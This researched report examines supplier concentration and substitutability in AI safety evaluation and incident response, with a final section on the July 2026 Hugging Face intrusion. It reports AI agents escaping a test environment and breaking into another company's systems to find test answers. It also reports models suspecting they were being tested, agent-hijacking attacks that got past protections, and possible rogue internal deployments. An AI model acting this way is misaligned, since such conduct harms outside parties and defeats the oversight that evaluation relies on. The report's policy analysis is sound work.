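# Supplier concentration and substitutability in AI safety services

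## What it means to depend on one supplier for AI safety work

An AI safety service is work that an institution obtains from outside rather than doing itself: evaluating AI models, responding to incidents that involve AI, or providing experts in an emergency. Governments, international bodies and companies all buy these services from a small number of suppliers. Some suppliers are developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, of which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the best known. Others are outside evaluators, bodies other than the developer that test a model or review the developer's claims about its safety.

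Supplier concentration is the degree to which a service comes from one or a few suppliers. Substitutability is how well and how quickly another supplier or method could take over. High concentration often comes with low substitutability, but not always. A buyer with a single supplier may be quite safe if a replacement is available. Having five listed suppliers may still leave a buyer badly exposed if four of them could not lawfully do the work.

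### The three services and who controls them

Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or faults, such as a capacity to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does much of this testing for the government. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology on 5 May 2026, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The new agreements gave it access to models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who got round its refusals.

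Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that all five major American developers were giving the centre access, but that this access was voluntary and the centre had no permanent legal standing. The government's evaluator therefore depends on the companies it evaluates, because nobody else can supply their unreleased models.

Incident response means finding out what happened in an attack or malfunction and repairing the damage. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, needed it in July 2026, when an autonomous system of AI agents (programs that carry out long series of actions without a person directing each one) broke into part of its infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, work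 out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It used AI models for that analysis and also brought in outside forensic specialists.

Emergency capacity is skilled labour or tools that an institution can add at short notice in a crisis. Two law students, Dagher and Xiao, gave an example in Mint's October 2026 opinion piece *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*. OpenCode, which makes a popular coding tool, reported 48 hours of continuous attack. It defended itself with commercial AI models until their safety filters stopped them from helping. Before the attack, OpenCode had applied to an OpenAI programme that gives defenders access with fewer safeguards, and by coincidence OpenAI accepted it during the attack. Dagher and Xiao want the US government to offer such access, with monitoring, to anyone under attack, for perhaps 72 hours. They are arguing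 for a policy, and the account is OpenCode's own, but it shows how close a company can come to having no help during an attack.

Incident response and emergency capacity overlap in practice, and a company under attack may well need both in the same week.

Public bodies are large customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the European Union's cyber agency ENISA, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry among the users of its cyber models or tools. NATO's use has reached 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in a month. These figures come from the seller, but they give an idea of how much public bodies already rely on it. Developers also buy safety services, so the same company can sell emergency capacity and buy evaluation. CBS News's *Trump announces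 formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House in autumn 2026 that includes audits by an external firm.

Developers of the strongest models have primary control over who can use them. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, Anthropic gave roughly 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it extended the offer to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber capabilities, so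 it was choosing which of them got help early. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own computers, and the developer cannot then withdraw it.

### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. Following the definition in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), one takes each firm's market share in per cent, squares it, and adds up the results:

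HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose three suppliers hold 60, 30 and 10 per cent of a market. Squaring the shares and adding them gives an index of 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600. The maximum is 100² = 10,000, for a sole supplier, and the index approaches zero when there are very many small firms. Squaring gives larger firms extra weight, so the largest firm in the example has 60 per cent of the sales but contributes 78 per cent of the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure, which is about 2.2 here. American competition authorities generally treat a market between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

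The Herfindahl-Hirschman index depends on which firms are counted. The authorities calculate shares within what the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* terms a relevant market, and drawing that market's boundary is often the hardest part of the exercise. *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (Snyder, 2024), a teaching note on the economics of high-tech industries, illustrates this with Jeff Bezos's 2020 testimony to Congress, in which he put Amazon's share at less than 1 per cent of a $25 trillion global market. On that definition, Amazon adds less than one point to the index. A narrower definition, such as online sales in one country, would give a very different number for the same company.

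AI has a version of this problem. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used over 13,000 public documents to identify business ties between AI organisations. For ties that concern AI models, they computed a concentration index of 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. This equals 360 on the scale used above, far below the threshold for even moderate concentration, and corresponds to about 28 equal actors. But the index is based on shares of documented relationships, so a small pilot project may count as much as a huge contract, and the researchers expect that weighting by revenue would raise the figure. A defence ministry that wants a top model on a classified network is very unlikely to have 28 equal suppliers to choose from.

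For safety services, the relevant market is the set of suppliers who could take over the job, which may be much smaller than the list of firms in the trade. Even a rival evaluator with excellent staff may lack the security clearance needed for classified testing or access to the unreleased model, and one with both may lack the capability. In the three-firm example, suppose the firm with 30 per cent has no cleared staff. For a buyer with classified work, the other two firms then hold about 86 and 14 per cent of the remaining market, and the index rises from 4,600 to roughly 7,550. If the smallest firm also lacks the needed skill, the index for that buyer is 10,000, although official statistics would still show 4,600.

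The index can also overstate dependence, because it does not account for how long switching suppliers would take. A company that buys all its analysis from one developer has an index of 10,000 on its own purchases, yet it may be able to move the work to an open-weight model in an afternoon if it has prepared one.

### When a supplier counts as replaceable

Under a more useful test, a supplier is replaceable if replacing it takes no longer than the interruption the buyer can tolerate and the replacement meets the buyer's stated minimum quality.

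The idea of a tolerable interruption comes from financial regulation. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers, requires each firm to set an "impact tolerance" for its important services. The PRA's *Impact tolerances* defines this as the maximum tolerable level of disruption, which firms must measure in time and, where relevant, in other ways too. Firms must set the limit at the point where further disruption would endanger, among other things, their own safety and soundness. The limit therefore depends on the harm an interruption would do, not on the repair times a supplier promises.

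Time to replace runs from the loss of the supplier until an adequate alternative is working, which includes more than signing a new contract. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), a paper on how banks should compare language models, notes that any fallback needs its own operational, security, legal and risk review. If a buyer leaves those reviews until after the loss, the time they take adds to the wait.

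The same paper offers a way to state minimum quality: the next-best model from a different provider is a candidate substitute if it is within a set number of Elo points on the ability in question. Elo is a rating scale borrowed from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. A buyer loses little by switching to a fallback 2 points behind, and loses materially more if the fallback is 10 points behind. This kind of threshold works for a well-defined task, but it captures less of what a buyer wants from an evaluator, where independence is arguably part of the quality.

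The American testing centre shows how an evaluator could keep all its technical skill and still become a worse substitute for an independent one. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to bring three of its senior officials into the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026), described staff at the centre reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about independence.

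Hugging Face's analysis of the attack on its systems passes the test, on reasonable assumptions. The commercial models it tried first blocked the work, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. The company did not say how long an interruption it could tolerate, so we assume one week. We also assume that the minimum acceptable result was a full timeline and a list of the credentials touched. Hugging Face published its account in the same week it detected the intrusion, so the switch and the analysis together fit within that limit, although the disclosure does not say how long the switch took. Hugging Face credited AI analysis with doing in hours what would usually take days. When it published, it was still assessing whether the attack had affected partner or customer data. If the minimum had included an answer to this, a week would have been too short.

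Suppose an electricity company joined Project Glasswing in June 2026. It can tolerate 30 days without its scanner for software flaws, and it would only accept a replacement from another developer that finds serious flaws as well as Mythos Preview does. Anthropic expected at the time that many other companies would have models of that class within 6 to 12 months. Even 6 months is far longer than 30 days, so the supplier fails the test. The forecast is Anthropic's own, and one rival might have had such a model before many did, but it would have needed one within 30 days to change the result.

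If the electricity company accepted a weaker model that anyone can buy, it might switch within days, and Anthropic would count as replaceable. Whether a supplier counts as replaceable therefore depends heavily on the minimum the buyer will accept. This is a good reason to write the minimum down before losing the supplier, because afterwards the buyer will be tempted to set it at whatever is available.

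### Substitutable, degradable and irreducible dependencies

A pass-or-fail test of whether a supplier can be replaced misses partial replacements. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, July 2026), written mainly for British financial firms, sorts dependencies on AI into three classes, which form the basis of its framework for managing resilience. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider within acceptable effort and time. It is degradable if the service could stay within its impact tolerance on a reduced or non-AI path, such as manual work or a fixed set of rules. It is irreducible if no workable fallback exists, so that the service fails when the AI component does.

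Shelby's examples come from banking. A bank has a degradable dependency if it answers customers with a chatbot but keeps a staffed contact centre that can handle the volume. The dependency is irreducible if a bank has replaced its rule-based system for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model and dismantled the old system. A dependency can move from one class to the other. If the first bank cuts its contact centre to save money, its dependency moves towards irreducible even though the chatbot has not changed.

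*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) counts a model as replaceable if the system can swap it for another or run in a degraded mode without interrupting policy, audit records or human authority. This definition merges Shelby's substitutable and degradable classes. Keeping them separate seems preferable for safety services, where a degraded mode can mean a much weaker test of a dangerous model.

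One service may need two entries if it involves two kinds of dependency, as evaluation before release does. The government's dependence on a particular testing team may be substitutable, if another team has the clearance and the skill. The government also depends on the developer for the unreleased model, and no other company's model can stand in for the one under test. If the developer withdrew, testers could still examine the product once it was on sale, but its safeguards would be switched on and the public would already be using it. Dependence on the developer is therefore degradable for a buyer that can accept late and partial knowledge, but irreducible for one that needs an answer before release.

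Shelby concedes that his classes are qualitative and suggests scoring the effort and time of substitution numerically in future work. "Acceptable effort and time" leaves much to the judgement of whoever fills in the register. Stating a tolerable interruption and a minimum quality leaves less to their judgement.

### Ways of losing a supplier

How a supplier disappears affects how much warning the buyer gets and whether waiting is a sensible response.

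A supplier may refuse to do the work. Automatic filters blocked requests from both Hugging Face and OpenCode without notice, and no person made a decision about either customer. A refusal can also be narrow, so that a supplier accepts all of a company's work except the task it urgently needs. A developer is broadly free to set such limits, whereas a licensed professional may owe duties to clients and the public that restrict when they can withdraw.

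The customer may decide to leave. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth outlined a six-month phase-out, as Tom's Hardware reported. A departing customer can set its own timetable, so this kind of loss tends to come with the most notice. The supplier had first refused certain terms, so the episode also shows that one kind of loss can lead to another.

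A third party can order a service to stop even when the supplier and customer both want it to continue. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two new models. The company could not reliably tell where its users were, so it withdrew the models from everyone, according to TechRadar's *Why governance and visibility are the real defense against AI sovereignty risks*, a column by the head of a security firm. Access returned after two and a half weeks, though one model stayed restricted to a few approved American organisations. Parts of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, also lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed restrictions, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

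Technical failure includes ordinary outages, which usually end without the customer doing anything. It also includes what Shelby calls silent degradation, where a model keeps answering on time and in the right format but its answers get worse, perhaps because the provider has changed the underlying model. The buyer does not look for a replacement because it does not know that the service has fallen below the quality it needs. By the time someone notices, the problem may have lasted longer than the buyer can tolerate.

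Insolvency is the most final way to lose a supplier. A bankrupt supplier may have no staff left to restore the service, and creditors may have a claim on the tools that a customer would like to take over. How much warning customers get depends on how much the supplier discloses about its finances. Customers could keep using their copies of an open-weight model after the company that trained it went bankrupt, but the company's updates and support would end.

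Buyers should choose a backup based on how they are most likely to lose their main supplier. If a European ministry relies on an American developer, a second American developer protects it against the bankruptcy of the first, but perhaps not against an American export order, which could cut off both at once (a common-cause failure).

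## The small market for outside evaluation of frontier models

An institution that wants a backup for its outside evaluator has few organisations to choose from. Most testing of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, takes place inside the companies that train them. A few small nonprofits, government institutes and young companies do the rest.

### Who tests the models and who pays

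*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation behind it, and then to that organisation's funders. System cards are documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Of the 519 evaluations cited, developers had done 68 per cent in-house. About 166 came from outside, or a little over two per card, compared with nearly five internal ones.

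The same outside evaluators work with multiple developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. A small set of foundations, companies and government bodies funds most of the visible work. Some overlap among funders would arise by chance in a field with so few organisations, but the observed concentration was significantly greater than chance allocation would produce.

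For a buyer, concentration among funders can matter as much as concentration among evaluators. If three evaluators share one main donor, the buyer can still use the other two when a developer shuts one out, but may lose all three if the donor stops giving.

The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. It would miss confidential payments and any test that a developer commissioned but left out of its system card. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear, because undisclosed donors would make the funding more varied than it looks, while undisclosed payments from developers would make the evaluators less independent. Counting evaluations also gives a short automated test the same weight as a month's work inside a company.

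### The four main suppliers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It became known for measuring what agents can do on a computer, and more recently has also studied whether agents might take unintended actions and whether anyone would detect and stop them. Donations from foundations, individuals and pooled funds pay for most of its work, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small amount. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free tokens that the companies provide. It has also deliberately diversified its funding. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, its predecessor received about $1.5 million in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, the dominant private funder of AI safety work.

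METR's access depends heavily on developers. Of the 15 model evaluation reports that METR lists from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 were produced in partnership with the developer. The other three concern open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

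Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, or covertly work against their developer's intentions. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Apollo examined a near-final version for strategic deception and sabotage. Its *Scheming research* reports near-perfect scores, above the human baselines, on tasks that measure the ability to sabotage AI research. In 2026 Apollo moved its work from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Such a company can take investment and sell services, so it depends less on donors, but AI developers are among its most likely customers.

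The other two are taxpayer-funded government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities and probes their safeguards. It has worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse, and in May 2026 it warned that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own was doubling about every 4.7 months. Its American counterpart, CAISI, covers cyber, chemical, biological and other national security risks. Both rely on voluntary agreements to get unreleased models.

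CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, illustrates what a strong outside team can add. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got past OpenAI's protections in about half of its attempts. CAISI can also test open-weight models without an invitation. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model CAISI evaluated did well on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported but worse on questions CAISI had held back.

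### Which tests another supplier could run

Fixed tests move most easily between evaluators. The British institute publishes Inspect, a tool for building and running evaluations. METR has released Hawk, a platform for running evaluations at scale, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that at least one government unit uses it. Open Philanthropy cites an early case of evaluators sharing the tests themselves, in which the British and American institutes used METR's task families when testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

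Work that requires judgement, secret information or long familiarity with a company transfers much less well. Nobody seems to have measured these transfers, so the entries below are inferences from what each organisation does.

| Work | Present supplier | Possible replacement | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring what agents can do | METR | UK AISI or CAISI, partly with METR's tools | Some comparability with earlier results |
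| Testing for scheming and sabotage | Apollo Research | METR, in part | Apollo's scenarios and its experience with earlier models |
| Reviewing a developer's internal monitoring | METR | Any expert team that the developer admits | Knowledge of the company's systems |
| Testing biological misuse without secret data | UK AISI, CAISI, the nonprofit SecureBio | One another | Little, if the substitute has access and biologists |
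| Testing weapons risks with classified data | Government institutes | Another cleared government team | Possibly the whole test |

Even in the first row, the replacement would still need the developer to share any unreleased model.

### Why entry is hard

Researchers starting a new evaluator can download an open-weight model and begin the same day, but to test an unreleased commercial model they need an invitation from the company whose product they may criticise. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios in July 2026 that evaluators "have to stay on their good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). He thinks this leads to short testing windows and limited access.

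An invitation may come with restrictive terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. The third adds employee-like access, and in October METR was the only evaluator in it. Anthropic told Reuters, for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship. This is understandable from the company's side, but it means that a newcomer cannot promise a buyer the freedom to publish bad news, which is the most valuable part of an evaluation, until the developer decides the newcomer has earned it.

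The group then has to hire from a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). METR, one of the best-known evaluators, lists 27 technical staff, so the six people at Anthropic equal more than a fifth of that number. Rules that protect independence shrink the pool further. Kalkar and colleagues would bar people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family hold its shares, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing. Both rules seem sensible, but they exclude many of the people who know the models best.

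Developers and evaluators have discussed another restriction, which would protect trade secrets by preventing a team embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. In a market this small, such a rule could make an evaluator unavailable to one developer as soon as it signs with another.

A new evaluator must also meet most of its fixed costs before it has any income. It needs secure systems and strict rules for handling confidential information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted end only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by code name. The tests are also getting more expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive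 told Axios that a responsible version would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million before any model took the test. An established evaluator can spread that cost over many assessments, but a newcomer may have only one.

Some evaluations also require secret information. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may draw on classified data about engineered pathogens, and governments do not let the most sensitive material leave their institutions. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, warn against exaggerating this barrier. Much biological testing measures how well a model explains or troubleshoots ordinary laboratory methods, which requires expertise in biology but no security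 clearance.

New laws may make entry more attractive. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This guaranteed market gives investors and universities a reason to train auditors now. But new auditors will still need to please the companies they audit, because those companies will commission the audits.

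### Losing an evaluator just before a release

Existing evaluators have little spare capacity to cover for one another. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before release. Several testers often share a single capped connection, so none can run a large evaluation in time. Leading developers release a model about every two months on average, and an evaluator that takes on a competitor's unfinished job will probably have to neglect its own work.

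Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 14 days, and a ministry is waiting for one evaluator's report on whether the model might evade human oversight. The ministry needs the answer by release day, so its tolerable interruption is 14 days. It will accept a replacement evaluator only if that evaluator can publish without the developer's approval.

If the developer withdraws access, the work stops that day, and a second evaluator would need an invitation from the same company. Recent negotiations suggest that this can take a month or more. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access on 12 September 2026, and the company signed its first agreements 65 days later, on 16 November. Anthropic took at least a month from its own pledge to announcing METR's access, although METR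 already knew the company well. Both negotiations concerned deeper access than an ordinary pre-release test requires, so these figures are nearer to an upper bound. Still, the substitute would have only two weeks to sign a contract, learn the systems, run the tests and write a report.

Suppose instead that the ministry had already arranged for a second evaluator, with a standing agreement and a working account. That evaluator could probably rerun the capability tests within days, but it could not reconstruct weeks of interviews and reading. The ministry would have new scores on release day but no sound judgement about evasion. The ministry's dependence is degradable only if the scores alone are useful to it.

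Losing funding usually disrupts an evaluator more slowly than losing access. An evaluator whose main donor withdraws usually has reserves, so it can keep its staff and access for a while. It would probably finish the report due in 14 days and cancel later ones. Free tokens are an exception, because a developer that withdraws them removes access and a large part of the working budget at once. The developer could replace lost funding with cash overnight, but METR's rules forbid that, and an evaluator that accepted would no longer offer the ministry the same independence. A new donor would be better, but because so few funders support the field, whatever made the first one withdraw may have affected the others too.

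The lack of an outside assessment need not delay a model's release. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model anyway. Apollo Research (2026) later named Opus 4.6 among several models that had speculated in their reasoning about being in a test. If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act elsewhere. Another evaluator with the same access would have faced the same problem, so replacing Apollo might have produced a report without adding much knowledge.

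### Whether more evaluators would help

This fragility is a reason to want more suppliers. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that having more competing evaluation developers, with varied funding, would improve quality and guard against a government institute becoming a "single point of failure" if its budget shrank. Brundage and colleagues also want the field to grow quickly without losing quality. More evaluators would mean more spare staff, more methods and a better chance that another could step in if one failed.

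The main reply is that an evaluator relying on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and that competition strengthens this reason. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they sold, and could go to another agency if the first didn't give a top rating. Risky mortgage securities received top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings.

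A little arithmetic shows how shopping around can undo the benefit of numbers. Suppose each evaluator has a 20 per cent chance of passing a model that deserves to fail, and that evaluators make their mistakes independently. If a developer can try n evaluators and publish only the best result, its chance of getting a pass is

1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

The chance is 20 per cent with one evaluator and about 67 per cent with five. If a neutral body picks one of the five at random and the developer must accept the result, the chance is 20 per cent again. Real evaluators share methods and opinions, so their mistakes overlap, and shopping among them would still raise the chance, but by less than this.

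Making evaluators easier to replace helps whoever chooses them. A ministry with five interchangeable evaluators can turn to the second when the first fails. A developer can also drop an evaluator that writes harsh reports, which gives evaluators a reason to write milder ones. More evaluators would still help in an emergency, but if developers continue to do most of the choosing, as they do now, routine evaluations could get worse.

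Developers can put pressure on evaluators through access as well as money. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but a developer can still offer it less access next time. Commercial ties add to the pressure on other evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for embedded evaluation by Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

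### The objection that evaluation serves the developers

Some critics doubt that these arrangements are independent. Their main example is the programme OpenAI announced in November 2026, under which the AI research organisations METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models from inside the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the team members and chooses which of its staff they may speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. She considers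 interviews with employees important because they reveal an evaluator's blind spots.

Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and that two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

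A second version of the objection concerns the questions evaluators ask. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluation focuses on catastrophic risks from the models themselves, and so neglects the needs of schools, employers and public agencies that use AI products. In their view, an evaluator can be formally independent and still follow an agenda that developers largely set. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, adds that alarming results can be good publicity. Investors can take evidence that a model is skilled enough to be dangerous as a sign of its capability.

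The evaluators' answer rests on their publication terms and their record. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information but not only because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo may not publish information from employees that OpenAI will not formally confirm and Apollo cannot establish for itself, but it may tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm it. METR can publicly question Anthropic's redactions, and Anthropic cannot veto its findings on risks and incidents. METR's report on the four developers also said that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, a finding that none of the developers would have chosen to advertise. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation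 exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

This answers the charge that evaluators merely endorse developers' products, but it does less to answer the complaint about scope. An honest evaluator with full freedom to publish can still miss a fault in a part of the company it never saw. METR implicitly concedes this by proposing private staff interviews and access to code and infrastructure close to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment of OpenAI would be narrower than METR had proposed.

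Evaluators used to work under worse terms. When METR reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open-weight model in 2025, its nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval of the published text, as METR (2025) disclosed in the review. Evaluators have since negotiated better terms, though a developer under less public pressure could presumably withdraw some of those concessions.

### Pooled funding

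Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies should no longer choose their own evaluators. Legislation would require the companies to pay fees in advance into a common fund, based on their size and the difficulty of the work. One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees and assign the evaluators.

Evaluators would bid with a written plan for the assessment. A committee with fixed terms and rules on conflicts of interest would check competence, security and staffing, then compare prices only among the bids that passed. Where several evaluators qualified, rotation or competition would spread the work. A company could challenge an assignment by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not name the evaluator it preferred. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work, regardless of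 whether the result was favourable or how many failures the evaluator found.

Two parts of the fund would directly affect how easily an evaluator could be replaced. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests and responses to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. Another account would support training, shared methods and new entrants. In the ministry example, the administrator would already have a list of qualified evaluators and the money to send a second one.

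Funding alone would not give that second evaluator access. The proposal therefore adds an arbitration authority with binding powers over access disputes. It also allows "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. Without such legal powers, a pooled fund would protect evaluators from financial pressure but leave them as dependent as before on the developer's goodwill.

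The precedents support some parts of the plan better than others. American public companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, but companies still hire their own auditors. Drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, but the reviewer is a single government agency. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority comes closer because it can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, shows the weakness of a voluntary version. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta for further money.

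Pooling also creates a new concentration. If one administrator pays every evaluator, its collapse or political capture would affect all of them at once. The fund would also depend on a few large fee-payers, and Kalkar and colleagues want the law to settle in advance what reserves to hold and how to handle insolvencies. They acknowledge that most of the necessary institutions do not yet exist, so the plan would not help a buyer who loses an evaluator this year.

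### Dividing the work between public and private evaluators

Another approach assigns different tests to different kinds of supplier. Thurnherr and colleagues focus on who should design each evaluation. They first ask who has the expertise, clearance, money and model access it requires, then which of those candidates would be fast enough and have the right incentives. They give more weight to public accountability when a failure could do more harm to people outside the company.

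Under this scheme, a government institute would itself develop a test for detailed bioweapon instructions that needs classified data and deep access to the model. The government would fund several outside groups to study whether a model helps novices with unclassified biology, and it might also require developers to build their own tests that others can check. It would take the same approach to cyber tests that use only the model's inputs and outputs, since much of the expertise is already outside government.

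This division would make private evaluators easier to replace in the middle of the range, where several groups could have the necessary skills. It would do little for classified work, where the government institute would remain the only supplier. The memo's remedy for the access problem is to have public institutes negotiate access on behalf of private evaluators, who would then risk less by offending a developer. This requires the institute to have influence over developers and be willing to use it, which is less certain for CAISI, given the doubts about its independence.

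Leicht suggests a different separation of roles, in which evaluators become more strictly commercial while government institutes and civil society decide which tests to order. The same donors often fund both evaluators and the groups that lobby for compulsory evaluation, which gives opponents an easy line of attack. Leicht's proposal might help with this political problem, but if most of a commercial evaluator's customers are developers, the risk of leniency returns. The proposal probably works only if public bodies have enough money to be major customers.

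For now, some outside evaluation depends on charity. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable donations, granted Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force running evaluations of AI manipulation for the European AI Office. The grant was meant to give the office measurements it needed before its new enforcement powers took effect in August.

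## Hugging Face's search for an AI model to analyse the attack on it

In July 2026 Hugging Face learned during an intrusion that a company under attack can have a much narrower choice of AI suppliers than it appears to have. Such a company seems to have more options than a ministry that needs an outside evaluator, because several developers sell strong models to anyone with an account and a customer can switch between them in minutes.

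### The intrusion

AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber skills escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face later dated the intrusion from 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July to 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, in a technical timeline that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

At the time, Hugging Face did not know who the attacker was. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine security signals, flagged the compromise. The company then closed the flaws, removed the intruder, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. According to the later timeline, as reported in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company had not raised the severity of its alerts as it should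 have, so the separate signs did not form a clear picture while the attack was running.

Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, co-wrote a post-mortem that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) released on 28 July. He reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not distinguish the agents' stray test code from real hacking tools.

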